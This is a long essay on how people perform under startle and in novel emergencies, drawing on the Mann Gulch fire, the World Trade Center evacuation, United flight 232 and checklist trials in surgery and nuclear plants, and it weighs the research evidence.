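The European Aviation Safety Agency therefore commissioned a study from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The resulting report, *Startle Effect Management*, describes a simple technique, developed with the airline KLM, for pilots to use after an unexpected event. Forty volunteer KLM pilots took part in a classroom session and simulator training, mostly in May and June 2016. They included instructors and pilots of varying experience.

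After the training, pilots could apply the technique in the simulator, and those who used it did better on some measures of behaviour, including how they collected information after an unexpected event. Classroom and simulator training together worked better than classroom training alone. The pilots rated the course highly and felt confident in what they had learned.

Training pilots to collect information makes sense, given that the Air France crew had usable speed readings for 40 seconds. But a pilot can feel more confident without performing better, and NLR found that pilots would need more repetition for the training to remain effective. NLR and KLM were also evaluating a technique they had designed themselves, and volunteers may have been keener to use it than other pilots. The study provides reasonable evidence that airlines can teach the technique in an ordinary training slot, but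 much less evidence that it would work in a real emergency years later.

Any such technique must also leave someone flying the aircraft. On flight 447, a pause to gather information would have helped only if the pilot flying had first returned the nose to a normal cruising angle and set enough thrust to hold the speed. While the monitoring pilot gathered information by reading the messages, his colleague kept climbing.

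Chen and colleagues recommend stress management and repeated exposure to startling events, though they did not test either. In their study, the more experienced pilots slowed down less on the number task. Practice may explain this, but pilots who cope badly with pressure may also be more likely to leave the job before they become experienced. Landman and colleagues suggest varying the type and timing of simulated emergencies, so that pilots have to recognise a problem before they can apply the procedure for it.

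## Mann Gulch and the World Trade Center: rigidity, freezing and panic in mortal danger

Researchers have to rely largely on real disasters to find out whether mortal danger itself makes people rigid, frozen or panicked, because people in a flight simulator don't expect to die. Two of the most closely studied disasters are the 1949 Mann Gulch forest fire in Montana, which killed 13 trained firefighters, and the 2001 attack on New York's World Trade Center, which thousands of office workers escaped.

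### An ordinary fire

On the afternoon of 5 August 1949, fifteen smokejumpers (firefighters who parachute into remote country) landed near the top of Mann Gulch, a small valley that runs down to the Missouri River. A fire was burning on the ridge along the valley's south side. James Harrison, a forest guard who had been fighting it alone, joined them later.

The smokejumpers at Mann Gulch expected hard work but no danger. Walter Rumsey, who was in his first season, told the official inquiry he recalled thinking only that the steep, rocky ground would make the fire awful to mop up (US Forest Service, *Mann Gulch Board of Review* transcript, 1949).

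The foreman, Wagner Dodge, went to meet Harrison and decided that it was too dangerous to work at the front of the fire. He planned to lead the crew down the north side of the gulch to the river, and perhaps attack the fire from behind. At about 5:45 p.m. he saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 150 to 200 yards ahead and blocked their way. He turned the men round without explanation and headed back up the gulch, towards thinner timber and grass.

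The grass was more dangerous than the timber. Rothermel (1993), in *Mann Gulch Fire*, used mathematical models of how fires spread to reconstruct the retreat. Out in the open, the wind drove the flames harder, and the fire gained speed faster than the men did:

| Stage of the retreat | Crew's speed (feet per minute) | Fire's speed (feet per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| From the turning point to where they dropped their tools | 170 | 170–280 |
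| From there to Dodge's escape fire | 360 | 360–610 |
| Beyond the escape fire | About 400 | 600–750 |

About eight minutes after turning back, Dodge told the men to drop their heavy tools. Two minutes later, with the fire about 50 yards behind, he stopped and lit the grass in front of him with a match.

### The escape fire

Forest Service trainers taught firefighters to get onto burned ground if they were in trouble, because it has little left to burn. The nearest burned ground lay behind at least 250 feet of almost solid flame, so Dodge burned a patch himself. He had never done this before or been taught to do it. He told the inquiry that it "just seemed the logical thing to do". It was a constructed decision, like the fire commander's idea of using a ladder belt, but Dodge kept a familiar goal and found a new way to reach it.

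He lay face down in the ashes while the main fire passed around him, and survived. None of the others joined him. The other two survivors, Rumsey and Robert Sallee, gave the inquiry several reasons why.

The men had not understood Dodge's plan. Sallee thought Dodge wanted them to run alongside the new fire, and that it would slow the main one. He believed the rest of the crew had understood, and gave Rumsey as an example, but Rumsey testified that he didn't think he had. Rumsey heard no instructions over the roar of the main fire, though he did hear someone say "To hell with that." Dodge thought the men near him must have heard his order. He knew only three of them, and they had no time to ask questions. Rothermel estimates they paused beside him for 15 seconds at most.

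They also had a plan they did understand, which was to reach the top of the ridge. Their trainers had told them that a fire slows down there, and the ridge looked close. Sallee and Rumsey reached it through a gap in the rocks and found safety on a patch of bare stone. The second in command, William Hellman, also reached it but died of his burns the next day.

### Weick's account and its critics

Weick's *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993) made the Mann Gulch fire one of the best-known cases in management research. Weick took the facts from Norman Maclean's history *Young Men and Fire* (1992) and argued that the crew lost its explanation of events and its structure as a group at the same time.

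According to Weick, the men believed they were at a "10:00 fire", one they would have under control by ten the next morning, and they explained away signs that it was worse. For example, they reasoned that the fire couldn't be serious because one of them was taking photographs. Then Dodge turned them away from the river without saying why. When he told them to drop their tools, they no longer felt like firefighters and began to act as individuals in danger, so his last order carried no authority. Weick borrows from Freud the idea that people in a group panic because the group has fallen apart. He notes that Sallee and Rumsey stayed together and lived.

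*Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), a blog post by Thomas Basbøll, uses Maclean's own book to dispute this reading. Smokejumpers at the time called every fire a ten o'clock fire, and the Forest Service had made ten in the morning its official deadline in the 1930s. The men had already given up hope of finishing by morning before they set off for the river, and the fire crossed the gulch where they could not see it. *A Demonstration*, an outline for a paper, goes further and denies that a collapse of sensemaking was decisive in the deaths.

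Basbøll makes a good case that the crew did not cling to the belief, but the inquiry testimony supports a weaker version of Weick's claim. Rumsey said that around the time the men turned back, they noticed the fire growing fiercer but saw it as little more than an interesting spectacle.

The evidence about the tools is also mixed. In a later article, Weick called the men's unwillingness to drop their tools a critical mistake and listed ten possible reasons for it. Dodge testified that the men dropped everything at once, and Rothermel notes that the official report placed all the tools within a 100-foot circle. But Rumsey remembered that some men needed urging and that he took a shovel from one of them. He and Sallee also passed Harrison, who was sitting exhausted with his pack still on. So some of the men probably hesitated, if only briefly. Rumsey did not know why they hesitated, and no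 one else's testimony shows that they felt they were giving up their identity.

Sallee told the US Forest Service board, when asked about panic, that the men "all seemed to act fairly cool". He was near the front and said he had not seen much behind him, so he could not say how everyone acted in their last minute.

Rothermel's reconstruction gives a simpler explanation for the deaths: the fire moved faster than anyone could run on that slope. The slowest men got about 100 yards past the escape fire and the fastest 375. The fire's speed explains why running failed for most of them, but not why they ran. Wildfire Today reports that Alexander, Ackerman and Baxter later estimated that Dodge's fire had burned an area of about 120 by 86 feet when the main fire arrived, which would have been enough room for all sixteen men to lie down. Weick's account of the crew's confusion is therefore still relevant,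 though noise, haste and a lack of training may be enough to explain that confusion.

The accounts are less independent than they look. Rothermel told Wildfire Today that he had worked with Maclean for several years, and Maclean used Rothermel's diagram of the race in his book. The exact times are also uncertain, and less reliable than the order of events. Rothermel relied on Harrison's watch, which stopped at 5:56, but another recovered watch read 5:42. According to Weick, Maclean also found that an investigator had persuaded Sallee and Rumsey to change their testimony about the timing.

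Frightened people don't necessarily run, at least when they know of something better to do. In 1985 another fire trapped 73 firefighters in Idaho. Rothermel reports that they were badly frightened, but nobody ran. They stayed together for one to two hours in large clearings, under reflective shelters, and only five needed hospital treatment. Unlike Dodge's crew, they had trained for this, prepared the clearings in advance and kept in radio contact.

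### Threat rigidity and dominant responses

Rumsey's testimony shows how danger can narrow a person's attention. He thought Dodge's fire was a good idea and considered crossing into the burned area if he had to. Then he felt the heat of the main fire on his back and forgot about it. He kept his eyes on the gap in the rocks and did not look to either side.

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed a general theory of such reactions in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). They argued that threat makes people and organisations take in less information, centralise control and repeat well-learned responses. An individual notices fewer cues and relies more on what she already expects. A group presses its members to agree and gives its leader more power. In an organisation, senior managers make more decisions themselves and enforce the rules more strictly.

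Staw and colleagues thought that rigidity could be harmless when a threat is familiar, because the well-learned response is probably right. Rigidity does the most damage when conditions have changed, as they have in a novel situation.

They also allowed that a group may instead split up, for instance when its members expect to fail. That would fit Mann Gulch, where the men scattered instead of gathering around their leader. But a theory that can explain both results is hard to refute unless researchers find out beforehand what the members expect.

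The part about individuals rests on *Social Facilitation* (1965), in which the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that arousal makes a person's dominant, or best-learned, response more likely. This helps if that response is correct and does harm if it isn't. Zajonc was interested in arousal caused by the presence of others. In a 1969 experiment, he and two colleagues found that cockroaches ran faster along a straight track when other cockroaches were watching, but more slowly through a maze. Emma Halfmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with another species in 2020 and did not find the increase in speed on the straight track.

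Experiments on people give more direct evidence about stress. In *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans* (2009), Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf had some volunteers hold a hand in ice water while someone watched them. All the volunteers then learned to make choices that earned two different foods, and ate one food until they no longer wanted it. The unstressed volunteers chose that food less often afterwards, but the stressed ones kept choosing it as often as before. Tom Smeets and colleagues (2019) found this effect only in people whose cortisol, a stress hormone, had risen strongly. So stress probably pushes some people towards habit, but not everyone.

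Experiments with groups support only part of the theory. Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly (1985) put teams of business students under threat in a management game. The teams used less information, as the theory predicts, but did not limit control to fewer people. James Driskell and Eduardo Salas (1991) found that navy trainees under stress became more willing to accept a partner's advice, even when they held the higher rank. The stakes in these experiments were trivial compared with those in a forest fire, so real danger might have produced more rigidity.

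Dodge is an exception to the theory. Weick writes that the escape fire "should not have happened", given the evidence that people under pressure return to their habits. Dodge may have thought of it because he had more experience with fire than his crew, and therefore more ideas to combine. It may also have been chance, because a foreman who thinks of something new in mortal danger is much more likely to become famous than the many who don't.

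### Leaving the World Trade Center

The office workers at the World Trade Center had no special training for such an attack. When the first aircraft hit the north tower at 8:46 a.m. on 11 September 2001, about 17,400 people were in the two towers. *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (2005), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on telephone interviews with 803 survivors chosen at random from lists of people with access to the buildings, and on face-to-face interviews with another 225.

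In the north tower, half the survivors from floor 76 and below had started to leave within three minutes. Those on floors 77 to 91, just below the damage, took longer, with a median of five minutes. Before leaving, about 70% talked to others, 46% collected belongings, 30% helped someone, 23% searched for people and about 3% carried on working.

These delays were not fatal for most people in the north tower. The tower stood for 102 minutes, and over 99% of people below the impact floors in the two towers survived. Nobody above the impact in the north tower got out, however quickly they reacted, because the aircraft had destroyed all the stairways.

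Delay mattered far more in the south tower, which the second aircraft hit 16 minutes after the first hit the north tower. Over 90% of the south tower's survivors had already started to leave by then. This figure is subject to survivorship bias because people who stayed on the upper floors were much less likely to live to be interviewed, so it doesn't measure how quickly the building's occupants reacted as a whole. At about 9 a.m., a loudspeaker announcement had told people that the building was secure and that they could return to their offices. Anyone who turned back was trusting what seemed to be the best information available.

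### Normalcy bias

Normalcy bias is the tendency to underestimate the chance or scale of a disaster and to assume that life will go on as usual. Haim Omer and Nahman Alon used the term in *The Continuity Principle* (1994). Writers often apply it to the office workers who stopped to shut down a computer or look for a bag.

The term describes what people do better than it explains why they do it. Most alarms in office buildings are false, and few people in the north tower could see what had happened. Someone who spent three minutes asking colleagues about a violent jolt was not necessarily refusing to believe she was in danger, though hindsight can easily make it look that way. If she expected to be out on the street for hours, it was also reasonable to take her keys and phone.

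People also judge danger by how others behave. In a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke came through a vent while volunteers filled in a questionnaire. Of the volunteers who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those in a room with two people working for the experimenters who ignored it. The photographer at Mann Gulch may have reassured his crew in the same way. Delay can therefore spread from person to person, but one person who clearly takes the danger seriously can also get a whole group moving.

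### Freezing

Many popular accounts claim that three-quarters of people freeze in a disaster. The figure usually comes from John Leach, a British psychologist who studies survival. In *Survival Psychology* (1994) he estimated that 10–15% of people stay calm and act effectively, about 75% are stunned and bewildered, and 10–15% behave in ways that make things worse, such as screaming.

The psychiatrist James Tyhurst had given similar shares in 1951, after interviewing survivors of a few fires and a flood. Neither set of figures comes from systematic observation of people during many disasters. Leach also thought that people in the "stunned" middle group could still act automatically and follow instructions. At the World Trade Center, nearly everyone below the impact floors escaped, so very few of them can have frozen for long.

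Leach's explanation of why some people freeze is more useful than his percentages. In *Why People "Freeze" in an Emergency* (2004), he argued that a person needs only a second or two to choose between responses she already knows, but at least eight to ten seconds to put together a new one, even in good conditions. On a sinking ship, the situation may have changed by then, and she has to start again. Leach based this on laboratory research and survivors' accounts, and did not time anyone in a disaster. If he is right, people in novel situations should be especially likely to freeze, and even a simple plan made in advance should help.

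Physiologists use "freezing" for a different response, which many animals show when a threat is near but has not yet struck. The animals stop moving, their muscles tense and their hearts slow. In 2010, Karin Roelofs and colleagues had people look at faces while standing on a platform that measured how much they swayed. People swayed less and their heart rates fell when the faces were angry. Roelofs's later review, *Freeze for Action* (2017), described freezing as a state in which a person takes in information and prepares to act. Freezing differs from tonic immobility, an involuntary paralysis that can occur when an animal is caught and cannot escape.

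Someone who stands still for a few seconds may be looking for a way out, unable to think of one, or physically unable to move. Neither an onlooker nor a researcher reading witness statements years later can easily tell which.

### Panic and crushing

The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli interviewed survivors of many disasters and concluded that panic was rare. In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), he defined it as acute fear with a loss of self-control, followed by flight without regard for others. Panic was most likely when people thought they might be trapped, felt powerless and believed they could depend only on themselves. People who were certain there was no way out did not usually run.

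By this definition, the men at Mann Gulch probably did not panic. They had good reason to fear being trapped, but they ran towards a place they had been taught would be safe. Weick's claim that a group breaks up before its members panic resembles Quarantelli's third condition.

John Drury, Chris Cocking and Steve Reicher (2009) interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies for *Everyone for Themselves?* Most described people, even strangers, helping one another and queuing. The researchers argue that facing the same danger makes people feel they belong to one group. The sample is small, and survivors may be reluctant to admit pushing someone aside, but the New York interviews also showed a great deal of helping.

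People sometimes compete to escape. In 1951 Alexander Mintz had groups pull cones on strings out of a bottle whose neck let only one through at a time. When each person could win or lose a little money, the cones often jammed. When Mintz simply asked a group to cooperate, there were no serious jams, even when his helpers screamed to create excitement. He concluded that jams arise when people see that waiting their turn no longer benefits them, not because fear spreads through a crowd. People in a theatre face the same incentives if they believe only the first few will get out, though they have far more to lose.

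Deadly crowd crushes often happen without panic or selfishness. Once a crowd is dense enough, people can't control their movements, and those at the back push forward without knowing that anyone in front is in trouble. Eleven people died this way outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati in 1979. The sociologist Norris Johnson studied police interviews with witnesses and found that people had tried to help those around them, and mostly stopped only when the pressure of the crowd made helping impossible.

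Besides normalcy bias, Omer and Alon described a tendency among officials to underestimate how well people will cope. An official who expects a stampede may delay a warning or make it sound less serious. The public then has less time to leave and more reason to compete for the exits.

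## United 232: experts with no procedure

At Mann Gulch, Dodge had only minutes to think of his escape fire. The crew of United Airlines flight 232 also needed a method nobody had taught them, but they had 44 minutes to find it.

On 19 July 1989, United 232, a DC-10 with 296 people on board, was flying from Denver to Chicago. A disk in the tail engine broke apart at 3:16 p.m., according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990). Haynes, the captain, writes in *United 232* (1991) that more than 70 pieces of debris hit the tail.

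DC-10 pilots rely on pressurized hydraulic fluid to move the rudder, elevators and ailerons, which they cannot move by muscle alone. The aircraft had three separate hydraulic systems and could fly and land with only one, but the broken engine disabled all three.

No procedure existed for this failure. A United vice-president told reporters that the airline had not trained crews for it because it seemed "extremely unlikely", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Struggle to Gain Control of Jet Told*. The manufacturer and the US aviation regulator had made the same judgment. The failure was therefore an unexampled event by Epstein's definition.

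### Steering with the engines

The aircraft began to descend in a right turn, and the first officer, William Records, could not stop it. Haynes took over, but his controls had no effect either. He then reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings began to level. A DC-10 has an engine under each wing, so extra thrust on one side swings the nose towards the other, and the aircraft then rolls in that direction.

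Height was harder to control. Without working elevators, the nose rose and fell in a cycle of about a minute. Whenever the aircraft slowed, it lost lift and descended, which made it speed up and climb again. Small changes in thrust could damp this cycle if the pilots timed them well, but each change could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect.

Dennis Fitch, an off-duty captain who trained other DC-10 pilots, was travelling in first class and offered to help. Haynes sent him to look at the wings, then gave him the throttles so that Haynes and Records could keep working the flight controls. Fitch needed both hands because the aircraft kept pulling to the right and the two engines needed different settings.

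They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, lined up with a closed runway because they could not easily turn left towards the longer one. The aircraft came down at about 215 knots, sinking at 1,620 feet a minute. The right wing dropped just before touchdown, and the aircraft broke up and burned. The crash killed 112 people, one of whom died a month later, and 184 survived.

### What the crew recalled, reasoned out and learned

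The crew's actions came from a mixture of sources:

| Probable source | What the crew did |
|---|---|
| Recalled | Ran the checklist for a failed engine, deployed a backup generator, lowered the landing gear by the alternate method, and prepared to land without flaps |
| Reasoned out | Used uneven thrust in place of the ailerons and rudder, and gave one pilot the throttles as his only job |
| Learned by trying | How far apart to set the throttles, and which way the aircraft would turn |

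Some of these entries could belong in a different category. Airline pilots practise flying with one engine out, so they all know that uneven thrust turns an aircraft, and Haynes may have recalled this rather than worked it out. The voice recording doesn't show which, because it begins ten minutes after the engine failed.

Fitch may also have prepared for this kind of failure. In August 1985, a Japan Air Lines Boeing 747 lost all its hydraulics, and its crew tried to steer with the engines before it crashed. An online encyclopaedia article, *United Airlines Flight 232*, states that Fitch had studied that accident and practised similar failures in a simulator. The source is weak, but if it is right, the emergency was less new to him than to the other three.

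The radio exchanges show the crew learning as they went. In his 1991 talk *The Crash of United Flight 232*, Haynes played a recording in which they first said they could make only left turns, then corrected this to only right turns. About 20 minutes later, they managed a left turn.

The crew also came to believe, wrongly, that they could control the elevators, and half an hour into the emergency they told the controller that they had them "pretty much under control". Haynes later said that they never had. The flight recorder shows that the control surfaces stopped responding about a minute after the engine failed. The nose was rising and falling by itself, so a pilot who pulled back at the right point in the cycle would have seen it rise as if in response.

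The crew did not always agree or know what would work. The Los Angeles Times' *Cockpit Transcript Details Last Minutes of DC-10* describes them debating whether to try the flaps, which also needed hydraulic power. Haynes wanted to try them, arguing that things could not get any worse.

Eighteen seconds before impact, Haynes called for Fitch to close the throttles. Fitch refused because the throttles were steering the aircraft. Haynes may have been acting from habit, since pilots normally reduce power as they land, but he also had a good reason to want less power because they were flying very fast.

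The crew radioed United's maintenance experts in San Francisco, who had more information than the pilots but found it harder to accept that all the hydraulic systems had failed. The experts kept suggesting that one or two must still work, and Haynes said it took quite a while to convince them otherwise. Once convinced, the experts had no suggestions for the crew.

### Attempts to repeat the landing

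The NTSB had DC-10 captains, instructors and test pilots fly the same failure in a simulator. They could control any one of speed, direction, rate of descent or touchdown point, but controlling all of them at once was virtually impossible. The NTSB concluded that nobody could have landed the damaged aircraft successfully and that training would not help. It said the crew's performance had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

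These results don't show that the crew were more skilled than the pilots in the simulator, because the crew did not land safely either. If the touchdown was largely random, some of the survivors owed their lives to chance. Haynes thought so too, and the Flight Safety Foundation quotes him as saying that what the crew tried "happened to be the right things". He also credited calm weather, daylight, flat country, and a shift change that had doubled the staff at two local hospitals.

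The conclusion that nobody could land such an aircraft applies only to a DC-10 with this damage. In 2003 a missile disabled all the hydraulics on a DHL cargo plane over Baghdad, and the crew landed it on a runway using only engine thrust. AVweb reports that NASA pilots also landed an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, using only engine thrust. However, that aircraft was undamaged, and a computer adjusted its engines.

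The manufacturer sent DC-10 operators a letter with advice from the simulator sessions, such as keeping the engine on the high side near its maximum continuous thrust. A later crew could therefore recall some of what Haynes and his colleagues had to work out for themselves.

### Routine and adaptive expertise

The four pilots had about 88,000 flying hours between them. Whether that much experience helps with a new problem may depend on the kind of expertise it produces. *Two Courses of Expertise* (1986), by the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki, distinguishes routine expertise from adaptive expertise. Routine expertise is fast and accurate performance on familiar problems. Adaptive expertise is the ability to devise new methods when familiar ones do not apply, and it depends on understanding why the familiar methods work.

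Hatano's standard example of routine expertise was the abacus. Skilled users can calculate very quickly by picturing the beads. A 1983 study by Hatano and Keiko Osawa found that champions could remember very long strings of digits but had ordinary memory for letters and the names of fruits. They showed very little of what psychologists call transfer, the use of learning in a new setting.

By contrast, Inagaki found that five-year-olds who had raised goldfish could make sensible predictions about a frog, an animal they had never kept. For example, they reasoned that a frog could not stay small because their goldfish had grown.

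Hatano and Inagaki thought that routine expertise develops when people repeat a procedure under stable conditions and are rewarded for speed and accuracy. They proposed three conditions that favour adaptive expertise: the task varies, so people have to adjust the procedure; not too much depends on each result, so they can experiment; and the people around them value understanding as well as performance. Airline flying meets few of these conditions. Automation and standard procedures remove much of the variation, and pilots should not experiment with passengers on board. Simulators can provide variation and a safe place to experiment, but only if the airline uses them that way. These ideas are proposals, and the examples illustrate them more than they test them.

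### When a familiar solution blocks a better one

Expertise can also get in the way. In *Inflexibility of Experts: Reality or Myth?* (2008), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave chess players a position and asked them to find the shortest way to force checkmate. The position allowed a five-move sequence that strong players know well and a much less familiar one that took three moves.

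Many strong players found the five-move solution but missed the better, three-move one. When the researchers changed the position slightly so that the familiar sequence failed, players of the same strength found the three-move solution far more often. The familiar idea had reduced experts to about the level of players three standard deviations, or roughly 600 rating points, weaker. But the effect shrank as skill rose.

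In a companion study, the researchers tracked players' eyes. Those who had found the familiar solution said they were searching for a better one, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered to the familiar one. A person can therefore sincerely believe she has an open mind while her attention stays on her first idea.

In Klein's chess experiment, skilled players' first ideas tended to be good. This is compatible with the blocking effect, because the familiar five-move solution still wins. In most emergencies a workable second-best plan is good enough, and stopping to look for the best one wastes time. The blocking effect is more worrying when the familiar plan only appears to work.

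### Practising with variation

In 2018 the researchers who had staged the same stall with and without a warning tested a remedy for predictable training. Twenty airline pilots practised handling either an engine or a rudder failure in 14 short runs in a simulated light twin-engined aircraft.

Ten of the pilots knew in advance what would fail and repeated similar runs in blocks. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the failures and varied the timing, the wind and the side of the aircraft affected. Before the first run of each pair, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong. Both groups flew for about half an hour.

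All the pilots then faced two failures without warning. One engine began to lose power during the take-off run, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. They had practised handling uneven thrust, but not landing with it.

| Result in the new emergency | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average throttle in the good engine at the critical low speed | 19% | 56% |
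| Average rating of how well they understood the problem (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.10 |

Too much throttle at low speed could roll the aircraft beyond the pilot's control. The groups differed greatly on this measure, by about 1.3 standard deviations. Four pilots with predictable practice lost control in the air.

The groups did equally well with an unrelated fault, a false airspeed reading. So varied practice seems to have taught the pilots how thrust, speed and control interact, rather than a general ability to cope with anything new. The test came soon after the practice, and ten pilots per group is too few to estimate the benefit precisely. Because the training was both more varied and less predictable, it is unclear which change mattered more.

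People may also learn to adapt from other people's mistakes. For *Using "War Stories" to Train for Adaptive Performance* (2006), Wendy Joung, Beryl Hesketh and Andrew Neal trained 59 firefighters with case studies of past incidents. In one version, the commanders made errors with serious consequences, and in another they managed the same incidents without errors. The results partly supported learning from errors. Trainees can see in a story of failure where a usual method stops working, which they may never see in a story of success. But the study tested firefighters on training exercises, so it cannot show how they would perform at a fire.

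### A snowstorm in an airline's control centre

*Assessing the Structure of Non-Routine Decision Processes in Airline Operations Control* (Richters, Schraagen and Heerkens, 2015) tested whether experts abandon their usual way of thinking when a problem is new. Fifteen professionals at a European airline thought aloud while they replanned its flights around a simulated winter storm. They knew the individual problems, such as delayed crews and a lack of spare aircraft, but no comparable combination had occurred in the previous ten years.

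The researchers coded each step in the participants' reasoning as knowledge-based if the person worked through the stages of a decision in order, or rule-based if the person took a shortcut, such as going straight from a weather forecast to cancelling flights. Rasmussen's theory predicts more knowledge-based reasoning in an unfamiliar situation, but 69% of the steps were rule-based. Two experts ranked the plans, and people who used more knowledge-based steps tended to produce worse ones (a correlation of −0.52).

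Richters and colleagues suggest that the best planners reframed the storm as several familiar problems and solved each with a known method. United 232's crew similarly treated parts of their emergency as an engine failure and a landing without flaps, but neither covered the central problem of steering.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. With 15 people, the correlation is barely statistically significant. One of the two judges had also taken part, though two years earlier, and did not recognise the scenario. Cause and effect may also be reversed, because someone who recognises nothing useful has to reason step by step and will probably produce a worse plan. Participants drew heavily on earlier jobs, such as crew planning or maintenance, so the storm may have been more familiar to some of them.

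### A label for success?

The Richters team used adaptive expertise to explain afterwards why some people had done well, but did not measure it. Rudolph likewise called the doctors who had found the right diagnosis "adaptive". Calling people adaptive because they solved a new problem does not explain how they were able to solve it.

The Japanese crew in 1985 used the same method as Haynes in a 747 that had also lost most of its tail fin, and more than 500 people died. If the American pilots were adaptive experts, the Japanese pilots probably were too, because both crews devised the same method and differed mainly in luck and the damage to their planes.

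An independent measure would have to score people before anyone knew how they would do in the emergency. Existing questionnaires, including one that Katerina Bohle Carbonell and colleagues published in 2016, ask people to rate themselves, but people can misjudge their own thinking, as did the chess players who thought they were still searching. A better test would give pilots several unfamiliar faults and ask them to predict how the aircraft would respond and explain why. Assessors who did not know the results would score the reasoning separately from the landing.

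Researchers would also need to record what each pilot had already encountered, so that they did not mistake earlier practice, such as Fitch may have had in a simulator, for invention. The score would then have to predict performance on another unfamiliar problem better than flying hours and routine skill do. If it predicted success only on related faults, as the varied-practice results suggest it might, adaptive expertise would be more like a good understanding of one system than a general trait.

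## Checklists in rare emergencies: surgical teams, nuclear crews and Qantas 32

The crew of United 232 had no checklist for losing all their hydraulics, but people facing a rare emergency usually have some written guidance. A cognitive aid is a checklist, manual or display that supports memory and diagnosis during an emergency. In 1924 the Philadelphia surgeon William Wayne Babcock proposed hanging a list of steps for cardiac arrest on the operating room wall and drilling the staff in it, but the idea did not spread widely in medicine for about 60 years. Such lists should help most when their writers foresaw the emergency, and their usefulness is less clear when the writers foresaw only part of it.

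### A trial in a simulated operating room

In *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery* (2024), Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues describe a randomised trial they first published in 2013. Seventeen teams of anaesthesia staff, nurses and surgical technologists from three Boston-area hospitals worked through 106 simulated emergencies, including cardiac arrest, massive bleeding, a severe allergic reaction and malignant hyperthermia (a dangerous reaction to anaesthetic drugs). Each team handled half its scenarios with checklists and half from memory, randomly assigned. Physicians then watched videos of the simulations and recorded whether the teams had carried out 47 key steps taken from medical guidelines.

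The teams missed 23% of the steps when working from memory and 6% when using the checklists. Every team did better with the checklists. According to Relias Media's *Checklist improves crisis management*, teams without a checklist took more than a minute and a half to start chest compressions when the heart was quivering instead of pumping.

The trial is strong evidence that checklists help people remember what to do, because each team worked both with and without them and the difference was large. But few surgeons took part, and the checklists presumably contained most of the steps the reviewers were looking for. A mannequin also cannot show whether those steps would have saved a patient. The researchers had prepared for every emergency the teams met, so the trial provides little evidence about novel ones.

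Completing a checklist step doesn't always achieve its purpose. Gawande and colleagues developed a routine checklist for operations to drain fluid from the brain. To reduce infections, it included a discussion about limiting the number of people in the room. Teams had this discussion in 25% of operations, up from 6%, but the number of people in the room did not change.

### Checklists in real emergencies

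Even in the simulator, some teams started with a checklist but put it down partway through the emergency. Participants were unsure who should read it aloud, and whether to pick it up at the first sign of trouble or only when they had run out of ideas.

The researchers later helped three organisations adopt the checklists and trained 362 clinicians. Six to nine months afterwards, they surveyed operating room staff at the two American organisations. Of the 645 people who replied, 110 (17%) had used a checklist in at least one case, most of them during a crisis in surgery. Of these users, 91% said it had not interfered with care. But only 19% of those surveyed replied, and people who liked the checklists may have been more likely to do so. The survey did not measure patient outcomes.

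A later randomised trial, *Medical crisis checklists in the emergency department* (2021), again used simulations. Clinicians evidently use these aids in real emergencies, but the evidence that patients benefit is still indirect.

### Procedures that start from a diagnosis

Most of the surgical checklists are event-based, meaning each covers a particular emergency. A team has to suspect malignant hyperthermia, for example, before it can turn to the right page. If the diagnosis is wrong, the checklist may only help the team give the wrong treatment more thoroughly. In the conference presentation *Responding to Emergencies and Abnormal Situations*, Johnston (2003) describes pilots who shut down the wrong engine while following the procedure perfectly. He thought this had become less common, but it still happened in simulators.

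Symptom-based procedures start from what people can observe. The surgical set has two, one for unexplained low blood pressure and one for unexplained low oxygen. A low-oxygen checklist might have helped Rudolph's trainee anaesthetists, whose patient had a blocked breathing tube, if it had prompted them to check the tube whatever they believed the cause was. The 2013 trial included a scenario that began with unexplained low blood pressure and low oxygen, but the researchers analysed it together with a bleeding scenario, so the results don't show how well checklists work when a team has no diagnosis.

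The nuclear industry moved towards symptom-based procedures after Three Mile Island, where operators misdiagnosed a leak. Some of the newer procedures aim to restore a safety function, such as removing heat from the reactor, whatever has disrupted it. Operators who have lost feedwater can start trying to restore it without knowing why it stopped. They may still overlook a second fault or find that two safety functions require conflicting actions.

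### Nuclear crews beyond their procedures

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, studied how much thinking detailed emergency procedures leave to operators. Up to 11 crews at each of two nuclear plants faced two simulated emergencies, giving 38 cases. The crews had to follow the procedures step by step, but the researchers designed the emergencies so that the procedures did not fully cover them.

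In one emergency, water leaked from the reactor's high-pressure loop into a low-pressure cooling system, and a pipe in that system later burst in another building. The early signs led the crews to the procedure for an ordinary leak. At one plant, this procedure had a step to "identify and isolate the leakage" but no link to the procedure for the leak they actually had.

An alarm had pointed to the low-pressure system just before the reactor shut down. Five of the 11 crews at this plant noticed it and checked that system's gauges, although no step required them to, and four of those five identified the problem early. Four of the six crews that missed the alarm did not identify the problem until someone phoned from the other building. In a real accident this delay could be serious, because operators might be unable to isolate the leak once the pipe had burst.

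One crew that missed the alarm found the cause without a phone call. The operators spread out drawings of the plant and suspected the seals of the main coolant pumps. They considered what harm closing the valves on the seal pipes might do, then closed them as a test. When the leak continued, they looked through the printed record of alarms, found the one they had missed, and worked out a plausible route for the leak within two minutes.

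The other emergency resembled Three Mile Island. The crews lost feedwater, and a relief valve leaked after they opened and closed it. They had a procedure for the lost feedwater but no guidance on finding the leak. They could also easily misread the falling pressure, because their own efforts to cool the reactor could have caused it.

| What the procedure contained | What the crews had to judge | What they did |
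|---|---|---|
| A step to find and isolate a leak | Where the water was coming from | 8 of 11 found a single plausible explanation for all the signs |
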